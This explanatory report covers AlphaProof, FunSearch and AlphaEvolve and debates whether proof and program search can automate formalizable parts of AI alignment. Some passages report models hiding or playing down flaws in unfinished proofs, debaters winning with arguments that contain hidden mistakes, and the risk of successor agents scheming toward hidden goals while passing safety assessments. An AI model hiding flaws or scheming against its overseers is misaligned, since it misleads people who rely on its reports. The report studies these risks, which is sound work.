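# Theorem provers and program search applied to the formalizable parts of AI alignment

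## How proof search and program search work

Theorem provers and program-search systems look for a mathematical proof or a piece of code, and a second program checks every attempt. Google DeepMind built three of the best-known systems, AlphaProof, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Nobody yet knows whether this kind of search could settle parts of AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when its behaviour isn't being checked. It is also unclear how much of alignment people can turn into checkable objectives, which are goals whose achievement a computer can confirm without human judgement. Three kinds of subproblem look like candidates. A verification condition is a formal statement whose proof establishes that a system meets its specification, the formal description of what the system must or must not do. A conjecture in agent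 foundations is an unproved mathematical claim about what agents, goals, beliefs and concepts are. A circuit hypothesis is a claim that a certain part of a neural network computes a certain function in a certain way.

### Formal statements, Lean and the kernel

A formal statement is a claim written in a language precise enough for a computer to check a proof of it. The most important such language here is Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. People write mathematical statements and proofs in Lean, and it checks the proofs. Here is a complete theorem with its proof.

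```
theorem swap_parts (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line states that for any two propositions P and Q, if "P and Q" holds, then "Q and P" holds. The second line proves it. Lean treats a proof of "P and Q" as a pair made of a proof of P (named hp) and a proof of Q (named hq). The proof of the theorem is a function that takes this pair and returns it in the opposite order. If the second line ended with ⟨hp, hq⟩ instead, it would give a proof of "P and Q" rather than "Q and P", and Lean would reject it.

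Lean's kernel does the final check. It is a small program that takes the finished proof object, works out what it proves and accepts it only if that matches the statement. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, use the same theorem as an example and explain that people usually build proof objects with tactics. A tactic is a small program that moves the proof forward by a step, for instance by introducing a hypothesis or splitting a goal into two. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether it came from a neural network or a mathematician, so a reader who relies on a network's proof has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the wording of the statement, but not the network.

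Checking is quick because the finished proof already contains every choice, and the kernel only has to go through it. Finding the proof means making those choices from a great many options. A tactic is a line of text that can name any theorem in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formalized mathematics. Even if only 50 tactics were worth considering at each step, a search for a 20-step proof would face 50²⁰ possible sequences, about 10³⁴, and would need to find one that works.

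### AlphaProof

Hubert and colleagues set up this search as a one-player game, modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier system for Go, chess and shogi. Each position is the current state of the proof, meaning the hypotheses so far and the goals that remain, and each move is a tactic. Every move subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. The game ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or the computing budget runs out.

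The neural network has 3 billion parameters. For any proof state, it lists tactics worth trying and estimates how many steps are left. The team first trained it on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics, then on some 300,000 pairs of proof state and tactic taken from human proofs in Mathlib. This taught it the syntax and the habits of human authors, but further improvement required practice at proving theorems.

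A theorem prover needs a new starting position for every theorem it practices on, unlike a Go program, and people have formalized only a tiny share of the mathematics that exists in ordinary prose. The team therefore used autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. They fine-tuned a Gemini model, starting from about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand, and used it to turn roughly 1 million natural-language problems into about 80 million formal ones by translating each one in many different ways. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, a single attempt was correct 60% of the time, with 81.3% in algebra and 33.3% in combinatorics. Wrong translations could still be used for training, because they were precise statements that the system could try to prove or refute.

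The main training is reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error from a reward. A scheduling program picks a statement and randomly assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. If AlphaProof's search finds a result that Lean verifies, the steps go into the training data, and the network learns to predict the tactics that worked and the number of steps that remained. The system discards failed attempts. No person grades anything in this loop, and the network never gets a reward for an argument that only looks right. The system spends less time on statements it always or never solves, and more on those it sometimes solves. This training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for 20 days, on top of about 100,000 TPU-days for the translations.

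During each attempt, the network guides a tree search. From the starting position the search works its way down through positions it has already explored, and at each position s it follows the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)

Leaving out a temperature setting, the search scores each tactic by adding an exploration bonus to Q, which measures how promising the tactic has looked so far. Q equals γⁿ⁻¹, where n is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a discount factor, so it is 1 for a tactic that finishes the proof and smaller for one that leaves many steps. π is the network's initial guess about the tactic, N(s) counts the visits to all tactics from this position, N(s, a) counts the visits to this one, and c(s) sets how strongly the search favors exploration. The bonus is larger for tactics the search has hardly tried and shrinks with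 every visit. When the search reaches a new position, the network suggests tactics, Lean runs them, and the system discards those that fail. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts that must all be proved, the search turns to the part that looks hardest.

AlphaProof applies test-time reinforcement learning to problems it still hasn't solved. A Gemini model generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, including simpler cases, generalizations, possible lemmas, and analogous statements. AlphaProof then repeats its whole training loop on these variants and the target, producing a version specialized for that one problem. On a benchmark of 258 past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two TPU-minutes per problem, 43.7% with twelve TPU-hours, and 58.3% after 500 TPU-days of test-time reinforcement learning. The last setting uses 360,000 times as much compute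 as the first.

AlphaProof's public test was the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, but failed to translate one of them, a combinatorics problem, on the first day. As a side experiment, the team also ran its own translation system, which correctly translated three of the five, the same three that AlphaProof later solved. For each problem that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof refuted as many as it could before attempting a full proof. It refuted 99% of the wrong candidates on one problem, 98% on another, and only 7% on the hardest.

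Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof proved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, each after two to three days of special training. Human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, and only five of them solved the hardest of these three problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds once it had a formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which was one point short of a gold medal and the first medal-level score by an AI system.

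### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

AlphaProof learns from a pass-or-fail signal, which is whether Lean accepts the proof. Program search needs a graded score because it repeatedly rewrites a program, scores each version and builds on the best. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch for problems that are easy to evaluate and hard to solve. They excluded theorem proving because they saw no clear way to give an unfinished proof an informative score.

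To use FunSearch, a person writes an evaluator, the code that scores candidates. It also helps to write a skeleton, an ordinary program with one function left open. The system keeps a stock of earlier versions of that function. In each round it picks two of them, orders them by score, labels them version 0 and version 1, and passes them to a language model with an empty function header for version 2. The model writes the body, and the evaluator runs the resulting program. The system discards the program if it crashes, exceeds its limits or produces invalid output, and otherwise adds it to the stock with its score.

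The language model does not change during the search. It generates varied programs, most of them useless, and progress accumulates in the population of programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues divided this population into separate "islands" to keep one mediocre idea from taking over all of it. Every four hours, the system cleared the half of the islands whose best programs scored lowest and restarted each with the best program from a surviving island. A result took on the order of a million samples from the model.

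One of the programs FunSearch found is a rule for bin packing. In this problem, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin immediately, with the aim of using as few bins as possible. A common rule, "best fit", puts each item where it leaves the least space. FunSearch started from this rule and evolved one that uses the tightest bin only if the fit is very tight and otherwise prefers a bin with room to spare, so that small useless gaps do not build up. In simulated runs of 100,000 items, best fit exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins by 3.79%, and the evolved rule exceeded it by 0.03%.

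AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, kept the loop and enlarged nearly every part of it.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it rewrites | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score one candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many accelerators in parallel |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
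| Effect of a stronger language model | none | better results |
| Number of scores | one | several at once |

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, is mostly sceptical of the system but finds the fall from millions of samples to thousands remarkable. AlphaEvolve's language models also receive more information than before, including the scores and outputs of earlier attempts and any background the user adds. They usually reply with edits to particular passages of code. To save computing, the evaluator can run easy tests first and drop weak candidates early.

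In FunSearch, the evolved function builds the mathematical object directly. For many problems, Novikov and colleagues instead had AlphaEvolve evolve a procedure that searches for the object. Each new procedure was given the best object found so far and a fixed time to improve it, for example 1,000 seconds, and was scored on the improvement. Early procedures made large gains from a crude start, while later ones were good at refining objects that were already good.

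The evaluator contains the mathematics of the problem. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) describes this from the perspective of a mathematician outside Google who had early access. Rewriting the evolving code changes the search strategy, while rewriting the evaluator changes the problem itself. Bérczi's toy example is to place N equal circles in a unit square and make them as large as possible. A candidate is a list of centres. Its score is the largest radius those centres allow, which the evaluator computes as the lesser of the smallest distance from any centre to a side and half the smallest distance between two centres. Evaluators for harder problems take more care to write. A score that stays at zero until the answer is perfect can't guide the search towards better candidates, and a careless score can be high for candidates that don't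 solve the intended problem.

DeepMind's team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. Davis points out that the team identified only the 13 problems with improvements and did not publish how much human time or how many failed attempts the improvements took, which makes the success rate hard to interpret. This is a fair complaint about the method's reliability, but it doesn't cast doubt on the 13 constructions, because anyone can check them.

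The most famous result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. For 56 years nobody had a method with fewer that worked for ordinary numbers and could be applied again, block by block, to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one with 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

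It reached this result by rewriting an optimizer, starting from a standard numerical routine that adjusts the coefficients of a multiplication scheme until the scheme comes close to giving the right product. The evaluator ran each rewritten version from many random starts and recorded the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The routine gives only approximate coefficients, so the evaluator rounded each one to the nearest whole or half number. The rounded scheme is exactly right if it satisfies 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, one for each combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry in the result.

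Davis objected that the scheme might not be very useful for real numbers, since it requires complex multiplications and each of those takes three real ones. Dumas (2025) removed this difficulty in the same month with an equivalent scheme that has only rational coefficients, published in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. Who was first is a little less clear than in DeepMind's account. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) mention in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in 2024, though his requires complex numbers. Later work has focused on the rest of the method's computation. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) presents a version with 48 multiplications and 204 operations that take less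 computation.

### A cap set by hand

FunSearch became known for its work on the cap set problem, whose smallest interesting case can be done on paper. In that case, the points form a 3-by-3 grid, and each has two coordinates that can be 0, 1 or 2. Points are added coordinate by coordinate, modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. A cap set is a set of points in which no three distinct points sum to (0,0). Geometrically, no three of them lie on a line, if lines may leave the grid on one side and come back on the other. The problem is to find how large such a set can be.

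Try (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Four points contain four triples:

- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)
- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,1) = (1,2)
- (0,0) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)
- (0,1) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,2)

None of these sums is (0,0), so the set passes with a score of 4. Adding (2,2) makes the set fail, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) is (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3. The sum (0,1) + (1,0) + (2,2) is also (3,3).

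The same definition works in any number of dimensions, with more coordinates per point, but the number of possible sets grows quickly. In eight dimensions there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points. *X-evolve* (2025), a paper on a later program-search system, gives the number of ways to choose 512 of them as about 10⁷⁷⁹. A computer can check one such choice almost instantly. Any two points determine the third that would complete a zero sum, so the computer goes through the 130,816 pairs and looks up whether each pair's third point is in the set.

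Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave FunSearch a skeleton program that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the point with the highest priority, skipping any that would break the cap-set rule. Every set it builds is therefore a cap set, and the score is the number of points. FunSearch evolved only the function that assigns priorities. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, though only 4 of 140 runs succeeded. The result was a short program, which is easier for people to understand than a list of 512 points. The researchers noticed that the program compares entries in mirrored positions, and they used this to work out an explicit construction by hand. More than two years later, *New Method for Constructing Complete Cap Sets* (2026) still cites 512 as the lower bound in eight dimensions.

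### What a proof settles and what a score settles

In the earlier 3-by-3 grid, no point can be added to the set that scored 4. The point (2,2) did not fit, and a few more sums show that the other four remaining points don't either. But a quite different set might have five points, and ruling that out requires an argument that covers all sets.

Suppose there were a cap set of five points. The three rows of the grid are lines, so each holds at most two of the five, and the rows must hold two, two and one. Take the point that is alone in its row. Four lines pass through it, including its own row, which contains no other point of the set. The four remaining points must lie on the other three lines, so two of them share a line. Those two and the lone point fill that line, so the three sum to zero, which a cap set does not allow. So no cap set of five points exists, and the maximum is 4.

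The argument covers all 126 ways to pick five points, so none has to be checked individually. No similar argument is known for eight dimensions. FunSearch's set proves only that the maximum is at least 512. There may be a set of 513 points or of 600, and the 136 runs that failed to reach 512 are not evidence either way. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions.

A single good construction can still lead to a general result if a theorem extends it. For example, pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another gives a cap set whose dimension is the sum of theirs. One set of 512 points in eight dimensions therefore yields 512² points in sixteen, 512³ in twenty-four, and so on, a growth rate of at least 512^(1/8), or about 2.181 per dimension. FunSearch's team used a better way of combining small sets to raise the proved lower bound on the growth rate from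 2.2180 to 2.2202. *X-evolve* then raised it to 2.2203 and reported that the gains were shrinking as the dimension grew. Lu (2026) made the next large improvement with a new argument. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* proves that the rate exceeds 2.2292, so every sufficiently large dimension d has a cap set of more than 2.2292ᵈ points. The proof reduces this claim about infinitely many dimensions to a finite list of cases and whole-number comparisons that a computer can check. The best upper bound that Lu cites is about 2.7551, so the true rate is still uncertain.

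Matrix multiplication offers the same contrast. AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications is for 4×4 matrices only, and it doesn't rule out a method with 47. (In arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1, a method with 47 exists.) On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a 111-page preprint about matrices of all sizes. It claims to prove that the number of operations in the fastest possible method for multiplying two n×n matrices grows as n^(9/4). Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that a computer has checked part of the proof. The upper bound of 9/4 was already known, so the new part is the claimed lower bound. The Chinese news report *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (凤凰网, 2026) says that, under this bound, any method would need at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up, for every n from 2 upwards. It adds that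 outside scholars have yet to review the result. For n = 4 the bound is only 12, so even if the proof holds, it does almost nothing to settle whether 48 is the best possible for 4×4 matrices.

Mathematicians who work with program search tend to use it before the proof stage, to find conjectures. Bérczi ran AlphaEvolve on three open conjectures in combinatorics and states that the method "does not replace proof". The runs produced procedures that worked on the test cases, and Bérczi then made conjectures about why they work, which still have to be proved. The 0.03% figure for the bin-packing rule calls for the same caution, because it comes from simulated items of one kind and doesn't guarantee how the rule will perform on the next shipment.

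A single example can settle a general claim only when the claim is false. For instance, "No input makes this program delete a file outside its own folder" is a claim about every possible input. A search that has tried a million inputs without finding a bad one has not proved it. If the search finds one bad input, the claim is refuted, and a computer can confirm this by running the program once on that input.

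## The case for using these systems on alignment

Developers want to know how an AI system will behave in situations they have never tested, and they can't fully learn this from more testing. A proof can cover cases nobody thought to try. Several people in AI safety therefore hope that machines good at finding proofs could do much of the theoretical work in alignment. Their arguments start from separate premises, so a reader could accept one and reject the others.

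### Mathematics before planning

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a LessWrong post from the winter of 2024–25, argues that theoretical work on alignment can be promising even if powerful AI is close, contrary to what it describes as the apparent view among people in AI safety. Its reason is that AI abilities improve at different rates, and formal mathematics should improve especially fast. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, which gives developers a clear signal for large amounts of reinforcement learning. AlphaProof had reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad a few months earlier, and OpenAI had just announced o3, a reasoning model with a large jump on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. The post forecasts that models would write near-superhuman Lean proofs within months.

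If AI systems were still fairly poor at long, open-ended plans at that point, theorists would have a window in which they could put questions to the equivalent of brilliant PhD students at any hour. The scarce skill would be asking good questions. The post gives the field two to three months to prepare before the window opens. A commenter who broadly agreed thought it could last several years.

The author recommended that researchers agree on formal definitions of the things they study, in every field that alignment theory touches, before the provers arrive, and that each researcher stockpile 100 to 1,000 questions to avoid losing a week or two deciding what to ask. The author also wanted the field to insist on formal verification for theoretical results. Most models of the time hid or played down the flaws in proofs they couldn't finish, and the author expected this to get harder to detect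 as the models improved.

When a reader asked to see the question bank, the author replied that it didn't exist yet because the questions couldn't yet be written in Lean. Lean's users had not formalized most of the objects the author wanted to ask about, such as computational complexity and Nash equilibria (combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone). The author started a project to write the missing definitions, but it quickly became too much for one undergraduate.

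### The record of 2026

The mathematical results came more than a year later than the post predicted. In mid-2025, the main news was still gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the disproof came from a general-purpose model, not a system built for mathematics.

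In August OpenAI released ten more results, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. According to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. The $2,000 excludes failed attempts, and Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the team had tried other major problems without success.

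On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, and most of the rest are general proofs, which program search cannot supply. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing effort equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

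On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by early December, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems in a few months.

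The post was also right that asking would become a bottleneck. After the August release, Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable, another company's already publicly available model, with a generic prompt and no internet access. It solved five within a day, as *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* recounts. This was an easier test than the original because the problems were already known to be within reach. Still, it took OpenAI's announcement for anyone to find out that a model outside OpenAI could solve those five.

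A success rate of one in eleven is most useful to a theorist with many questions. Submitting 1,000 would yield about 90 answers and cost $100,000 to $1 million, if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. But the rate probably wouldn't carry over to alignment. Mathematicians had already given precise statements of the problems OpenAI chose, some of them generations ago, and much of alignment theory has not yet been stated precisely.

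Insisting on formal proofs looks sensible in hindsight. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the October papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean. Leech and colleagues found that only 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof at release, so most would have failed the LessWrong author's standard. There is also still a shortage of definitions. Xena's example is the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. One current attempt just to state it in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

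The part of the forecast about planning is harder to judge. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) argues that superhuman research did come before broad autonomy in the real world, and calls this order lucky because the labs were training their models for both. Geoffrey Irving, a cofounder of the alignment organization Resolution, doesn't expect the gap to last. In an interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, Irving predicted that intuition, loose planning and other skills without a clean reward would lag behind the checkable ones, but not by years. If that's right, theorists who spend a year preparing for the window could miss much of it.

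### Kosoy's argument for proof assistants

After AlphaProof's Olympiad result in 2024, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, argued that good enough AI proof assistants would speed up the field enormously and might make the difference between success and failure. Her argument doesn't depend on AI developing planning ability late.

Much of the work in agent foundations is a search for the right formalization, and proofs are one essential part of that search. Kosoy was clear that the field is more than a list of problems to solve. A researcher might propose a definition of when one agent can trust another, try to prove that this kind of trust survives when the second agent learns something new, and revise the definition if the proof fails. A fast prover shortens each round, which helps until something other than proofs becomes the bottleneck.

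The October release shows one way that point could come early. The day after it, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human seemed to have understood any of the proofs yet. One of them settled the unique games conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. An unreadable proof could be enough for a developer who only needs to know that a verification condition holds, but it would be much less useful to someone revising a definition, who wants to know why the proof works.

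Kosoy also argued that proof assistants are a relatively safe way to use AI capability for alignment, and that their benefit grows as AI gets more dangerous. Proof assistants could also advance capabilities research, but only weakly, because theorem discovery had not driven progress in AI. If that changed, Kosoy thought it would be great news in itself, because it would mean that people finally understood something about what they were doing.

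Kosoy defended only a hypothetical safety-conscious project that builds proof assistants for agent foundations without leaking dangerous knowledge or using it for other purposes. Kosoy explicitly excluded DeepMind's work on proof assistants, and doesn't consider its parent company, Alphabet, a responsible actor. The hypothetical project would keep its methods and code private, and might let only selected people use the prover, as an online service.

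A commenter replied that the training methods were more dangerous than the theorems, because they could make general models better at reasoning. Kosoy agreed that some techniques might transfer and relied on secrecy to keep them from spreading. The commenter then objected that a prover might need so much computing power that only a large company could afford to build it, and that the ideas would probably spread from there. AlphaProof supports the concern about computing power, since its training took far more than a small research group could afford.

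Since then, the large companies have built general-purpose models that are strong provers, without Kosoy's safeguards in mind. An alignment researcher who uses one of these models for a proof adds little to the danger, because the model already exists. Kosoy's condition still matters for new methods that alignment researchers develop themselves, such as ways to get AI agents to do research with less supervision.

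### Resolution's bet on theory

The largest investment in automated alignment theory so far is at Resolution, a nonprofit research organization that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Clark (2026) described its plan in the AI newsletter *Import AI 461* as a portfolio of under-resourced research bets.

Irving came from the UK's AI Security Institute, where he was chief scientist, and brought Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from its alignment team. The other founders, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. The theory is a mathematical account of how neural networks learn and generalize. Coefficient Giving has given Resolution a grant of $160 million, of which $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. For comparison, the AI Security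 Institute's alignment team previously ran a £30 million funding programme.

The founders complain that AI companies' safety work is almost entirely empirical. Results from experiments on today's models may not hold for much stronger ones, and Irving has seen poor generalization firsthand. Around 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow model was fairly good at avoiding racist answers to factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

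In its launch post, Resolution argues that theory allows more automation than experiments alone. AI agents can produce huge quantities of research, but it is hard to tell real progress from apparent progress. Proofs help with this, and the founders' rule of thumb is that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving gave the further reason that models do best at tasks with a verifiable reward, which a proof provides.

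Suppose AI agents propose a hundred ways for models to supervise the training of stronger models. Experiments would show how well each method works with today's models. A theorist could also write down a simplified mathematical model of a superintelligent system and use a prover to check whether each method works in it. If a method fails even in this simplified setting, it has a problem that small experiments might miss. Methods that pass still need testing, because the mathematical model leaves so much out. Resolution wants ideas to pass both the experiments and the mathematical checks. Its founders expect their theories and proofs to be "toy", so an experiment could add confidence even after a formal proof.

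The theorems they want most are asymptotic guarantees. Such a guarantee promises that a training method brings the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level if some quantity, such as training time or the amount of data, is large enough. Write n for that quantity, ε for the tolerable risk and A for the theorem's assumptions. The guarantee then has this form:

If A holds, there is a number N such that P(unsafe behaviour) ≤ ε for every n ≥ N.

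This leaves two large gaps. The theorem may not give the value of N, which could be more training than is feasible, and A may be false for real systems. Such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution aims to prove guarantees under explicit assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks, and then use experiments to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

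Debate shows how much depends on A. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. A theorem might assume that the honest debater can find a flaw in any flawed argument. Beth Barnes tested debate at OpenAI with people in place of the models, arguing about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. One winning strategy was to give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could locate, so the honest side could only say that there was probably a flaw. Irving regards this as an unsolved problem for every method in which models help to supervise themselves, and told 80,000 Hours that nobody can currently prove such a method works, even in a toy setting. Even if honest play is the stable outcome of a debate game, that helps only on the further assumption that practical training reaches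 it.

Resolution has published one early test of its automation, a formalization of resolution of singularities, which is a theorem from algebraic geometry that singular learning theory relies on. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 478*, a researcher worked with AI agents on a readable outline and a detailed 112-page plan, then left an orchestrating agent to carry out the plan with other agents. The work took about a week and an estimated $135,000 in tokens, and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. Resolution has since used the resulting library to extend parts of singular learning theory.

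The theorem was already known and the plan closely followed published work, so the result wasn't a discovery about alignment. But it was the kind of groundwork that the undergraduate on LessWrong had been unable to do less than two years before. It also casts some doubt on the idea that systems good at mathematics are bad at planning. Agents can already keep a long project going, at least when Lean can check the pieces and a person has supplied the plan.

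All of Resolution's bets could fail. Its founders wrote at the launch that they were not confident automation would work in time, even if the AI systems involved weren't scheming against them. Research requires judgement about which theorems to prove, and choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. The founders thought that the models of mid-2026 had much less of this judgement than the best human researchers, and that mistakes in judgement would sometimes be very hard to catch. Irving also thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years, which would leave little time for the work.

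The founders are less doubtful that alignment is possible at all. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement when Yudkowsky suggested that current human institutions could not align superintelligence. Resolution would also count some negative results as useful. If it finds only obstacles, it intends to publicize them, which is one reason its founders wanted to stay outside the AI companies.

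### Common ground and the question of narrow systems

These optimists all expect machines to take over much of the proving before they take over the choice of what to prove. According to *Asking the Right Question* (2026), a person doesn't need to keep every line of a generated proof in mind, but still has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. None of the optimists' arguments requires a proof that a deployed AI system is safe, which is the more ambitious goal of guaranteed safe AI.

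The LessWrong author would accept only formally verified proofs, while Resolution is less strict. It uses Lean for some projects, but it also wants frontier models to do informal mathematics, and its founders consider even a "pseudo-proof" worth hundreds of experiments. Informal work is faster and doesn't have to wait for definitions to be written in Lean. But someone has to notice when a model has glossed over a gap, which is the problem that worried the LessWrong author.

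Proponents disagree more sharply about whether the prover should be a narrow system, one that can perform only one kind of task. Kosoy comes closest to wanting this, with a closed project whose methods serve only agent foundations. The LessWrong author needed AI's general planning ability to lag behind its mathematical ability, but would accept proofs from either AlphaProof or a general model like o3. Resolution has no such requirement, and its launch post lists Codex and Claude Code, general coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as everyday tools.

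In 2026, general-purpose models produced the unit-distance disproof and the results that followed it, which supports Resolution's view of what such models can do. That doesn't settle whether relying on them is wise. Lean can check a proof from an untrusted model but not the model's advice about which definition to adopt, and Resolution wants help with both proofs and definitions. Some of its own staff have reservations. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen was unsure how much AI would speed up the team's research, and had worried before joining that work on automation might improve AI capabilities.

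## The case that the hardest parts have no checkable answer

Proof search can settle a question only after someone has stated it precisely, and someone must then judge what the answer means for a real AI system. Sceptics think that most of the difficulty in alignment lies in those two jobs, so even a perfect prover would not remove it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed argument of this kind. Two of its four authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, launched Resolution with others a month later.

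### Correct results and a wrong verdict

The paper is about a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, and each generation of agents helps establish that the next one is safe. Every round ends with an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated, so that among agents given a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred is scheming. If the result is good enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps assess its successor.

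Bowkis and colleagues worry that this plan could fail even if the agents have no hidden agenda and work with careful people. The agents could produce research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that nobody notices, and the developers would then deploy a misaligned system in the belief that they had succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibilities that the agents sabotage the research or that nobody finds a way to align the next generation.

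The argument starts from the alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success on which experts agree, while fuzzy tasks lack such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905. Physicists could recover from such mistakes because they kept testing their ideas, but in alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before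 anyone finds the error.

One of the two most important hard-to-supervise tasks is judging whether a measurement captures what the developers care about. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI a real chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so researchers study proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network, and weaker models that they train to misbehave on purpose. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the system itself. Capabilities researchers have this problem much less often, because they can usually measure the property they want to improve. A theorem prover doesn't remove the need for this judgement, because a theorem about a simplified training process is also a proxy, and Lean can't check how closely real training resembles the simplified version.

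The other task is to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some reason to think the next agent isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of why AI models behave as they do, and that theory is wrong, they can all be misleading at once.

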